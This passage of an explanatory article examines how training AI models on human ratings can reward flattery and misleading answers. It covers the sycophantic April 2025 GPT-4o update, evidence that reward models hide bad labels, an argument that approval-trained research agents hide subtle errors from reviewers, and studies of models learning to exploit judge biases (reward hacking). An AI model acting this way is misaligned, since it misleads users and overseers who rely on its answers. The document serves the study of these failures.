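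They repeated one of the three training runs with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the other two runs.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes Wen and colleagues' defense of their design, which is that many developers have to shorten texts and real raters don't have time to check long sources. This is a fair description of some rating work, but it limits the result to what can happen when neither the model nor its judge can check the facts. People did approve more of that model's wrong answers, but the figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people.

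### The GPT-4o update

The critics accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions.

The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People who click these buttons are rating answers to their own questions, which Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy.

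The update then looked good in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI decided the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

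The company changed several things at once, so it can't determine from its own early assessment how much the clicks contributed. But whatever the cause, the user test was a poor safeguard, because if users' clicks had rewarded flattery during training, other users were likely to approve of it afterwards.

### Why the usual accuracy check misses bad labels

Developers commonly test a reward model by measuring how often it gives the higher reward to the answer that raters preferred. Wu tested how well this accuracy figure reveals bad data. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, reversed some of the labels at random so that the rejected answer counted as the preferred one, and trained two reward models of very different sizes on the altered data.

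The reward signal, the average amount by which the preferred answer outscored the rejected one, halved in the smaller model when 16.3% of labels were wrong and in the larger model when 32.6% were. Accuracy changed little at low error rates, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed.

A short calculation explains the difference. If raters prefer answer A with probability P and Wu reverses a share s of the labels, the data show A winning with probability:

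P × (1 − s) + (1 − P) × s

If P is 80% and s is 30%, A wins 62% of the time in the altered data, and its lead in reward falls from 1.39 to 0.49. Accuracy doesn't change, because it depends only on which answer has the higher reward, and that is still A.

Errors on close calls did the most damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest reward leads, the signal almost disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest leads left it mostly intact. People are also less consistent on close calls, and a feature such as tone can more easily decide them.

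Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels were reversed, a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks no higher than randomly chosen answers. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

A bias that raters share would be even harder to detect this way than randomly reversed labels. Wu tested the reward models on unaltered labels, but a developer's test labels usually come from the same kind of raters as the training labels. If those raters prefer confident answers, a reward model that learns this bias will predict the test labels more accurately.

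### Why the remaining errors are hard to catch

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* applies similar reasoning to AI agents that do safety research. If developers train agents on reviewers' approval, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose an agent's first 100 reports contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. This invented table compares two things that training might do:

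| Reports | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 |
| Training removes most obvious errors | 8 | 20 | 9 | 19 |
| Training removes half the obvious errors and disguises the rest | 0 | 60 | 6 | 54 |

In the second row, the reports are better than before, although reviewers now catch only a third of the errors. In the third row, twice as many errors get past them. Reviewers see far fewer errors than before in both cases, so they can't easily tell the two apart. Their catch rate on old planted errors wouldn't help, because the agent no longer makes errors of that kind.

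The paper argues for this concentration but doesn't measure it. The closest evidence is Wen and colleagues' experiment, which has the flaws described above. The argument also doesn't establish which row of the table is more likely, so it leaves open whether training on approval makes the approved work safer or more dangerous.

### Subtracting a bias from the ratings

A developer who knows about a bias can add it to the Bradley–Terry formula:

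P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + γz)))

Here z is the amount of the unwanted feature in A minus the amount in B, and γ is how strongly the feature sways raters. The developer estimates γ along with the rewards, then ranks the models by their rewards alone. The ranking predicts how the models would compare if their answers had equal amounts of the feature.

The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors to compare answers from two unnamed ones. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted the ranking for length, headings, bold text and lists. They divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so 20 extra words matter more when the answers are short. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet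 rose. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the site's default since May 2025.

In the invented example about medical answers, suppose raters choose a developer's new model over its old one 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds. The new model's answer is always more assertive than the old one's. Using controlled pairs, the developer estimates that assertiveness adds 0.62. Subtracting this leaves −0.21, so raters would choose the new model only 45% of the time if both models had the same tone.

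The correction is only as precise as the measurement of the raters' bias. In the controlled pairs, the 95% interval for how often raters chose the assertive version was 59% to 71%. The corrected win rate is 51% at the low end of that interval and 38% at the high end, and uncertainty in the original 60% widens the range further. The new model is probably worse than the old one, but the developer can be more confident that the 60% win rate isn't good evidence of an improvement.

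Ordinary comparisons between these two models couldn't have provided the 0.62. Because the new model is always the more assertive, the same votes would result if it were 0.41 better and tone didn't matter, or if it were 0.21 worse and tone added 0.62. A public leaderboard can separate tone from quality because it has many models whose style varies from answer to answer, but it has a different problem.

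### When the adjustment removes quality

A regression on ordinary votes can't separate raters' taste for length from the value of what longer answers add. If longer answers lead by 0.5, with 0.2 from taste and 0.3 from added value, adjusting for length removes the whole 0.5 and penalises a model for being thorough. Controlled pairs avoid this problem.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's website for comparing models. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by ten or more places in the ranking. The live website makes a simpler adjustment, which moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

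The researchers then compared the rankings with tests of ability that don't depend on people's votes. For the 38 models with scores on a broad index of capabilities, the correlation with the index was 0.72 for the unadjusted ranking, 0.70 for the ranking adjusted only for formatting, and 0.64 for the fully adjusted ranking. The ranking adjusted for formatting also matched the other six tests slightly less well than the unadjusted one. These differences could be due to chance, and many models, including GPT-5.3, had no scores, but the results don't support the idea that adjustment brings a ranking closer to real ability.

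A single number may not describe a bias well. A standard increase in bold text went with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 7% higher odds when they voted after a longer conversation. A developer who subtracts the average will correct too little in some cases and too much in others. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing rankings with and without the adjustment, which at least shows readers how much it changes a model's place.

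### Correcting the reward

Developers can similarly subtract a penalty from a reward model's scores before training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. When agreeing answers score 0.41 higher than correcting ones, the penalty is 0.41 for each answer that agrees with a false belief. The model's rate of agreement then stays at its original level, 30% in the earlier example, rather than falling to zero.

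The penalty requires a program that recognises when an answer endorses a false belief. It will make mistakes, especially when an answer supports the belief through its selection of facts, and the chatbot can learn to exploit those mistakes. The researchers prove that the penalty is the smallest possible, but they haven't trained a model with it.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. A simple correction that needed few labelled examples reduced some biases without making the rewards less useful, but did not work on others.

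General-purpose defences have had mixed results. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested three types of reward model designed to resist exploitation, and biased answers became more common during training with all three. With one type, which averages several reward models, biased answers eventually replaced unbiased ones entirely. The other two limited the bias better, but answer quality improved little.

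### The next unmeasured bias

Developers can correct only for biases that someone has thought to measure. Chatbot Arena's first adjustment covered length and formatting but not tone. Its operators later noticed that newer models had become more emotionally expressive, and Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that emoji and a positive tone were also associated with winning votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Cheerful answers may also be better in other ways, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of bias.

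Training can expose such gaps faster than people do, because it reinforces anything that raises the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested this by listing the tricks a chatbot had learned and retraining the reward model to reject them. When the researchers trained a chatbot with the new reward model, its reward kept rising while its score on a separate test rose and then fell. Most of the tricks it had learned weren't on the original list.

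Models don't learn to exploit every bias, though. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave an AI judge one bias at a time. Models in training learned to exploit its biases towards certain words and towards self-praise on both sets of tasks. But they didn't exploit its bias about tone on one set or its bias about format on the other. The researchers suspect that the models rarely produced the favoured tone or format, and so had little chance to learn that it raised their scores. This fits the derivation by Shapira and colleagues, in which training has little early effect on a behaviour the original model almost never shows. With longer training, models might still learn to exploit these biases.

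Developers therefore need a warning that doesn't require them to identify the bias first. They can hold back from training some tasks whose answers experts or computer programs can check, and test the chatbot on them as training proceeds. If its reward keeps rising while its score on these tasks falls, it is probably exploiting something, even if nobody yet knows what. The warning works only if whoever wrote the answer key doesn't share the raters' bias, and developers can learn little from it about tasks that have no checkable answer.
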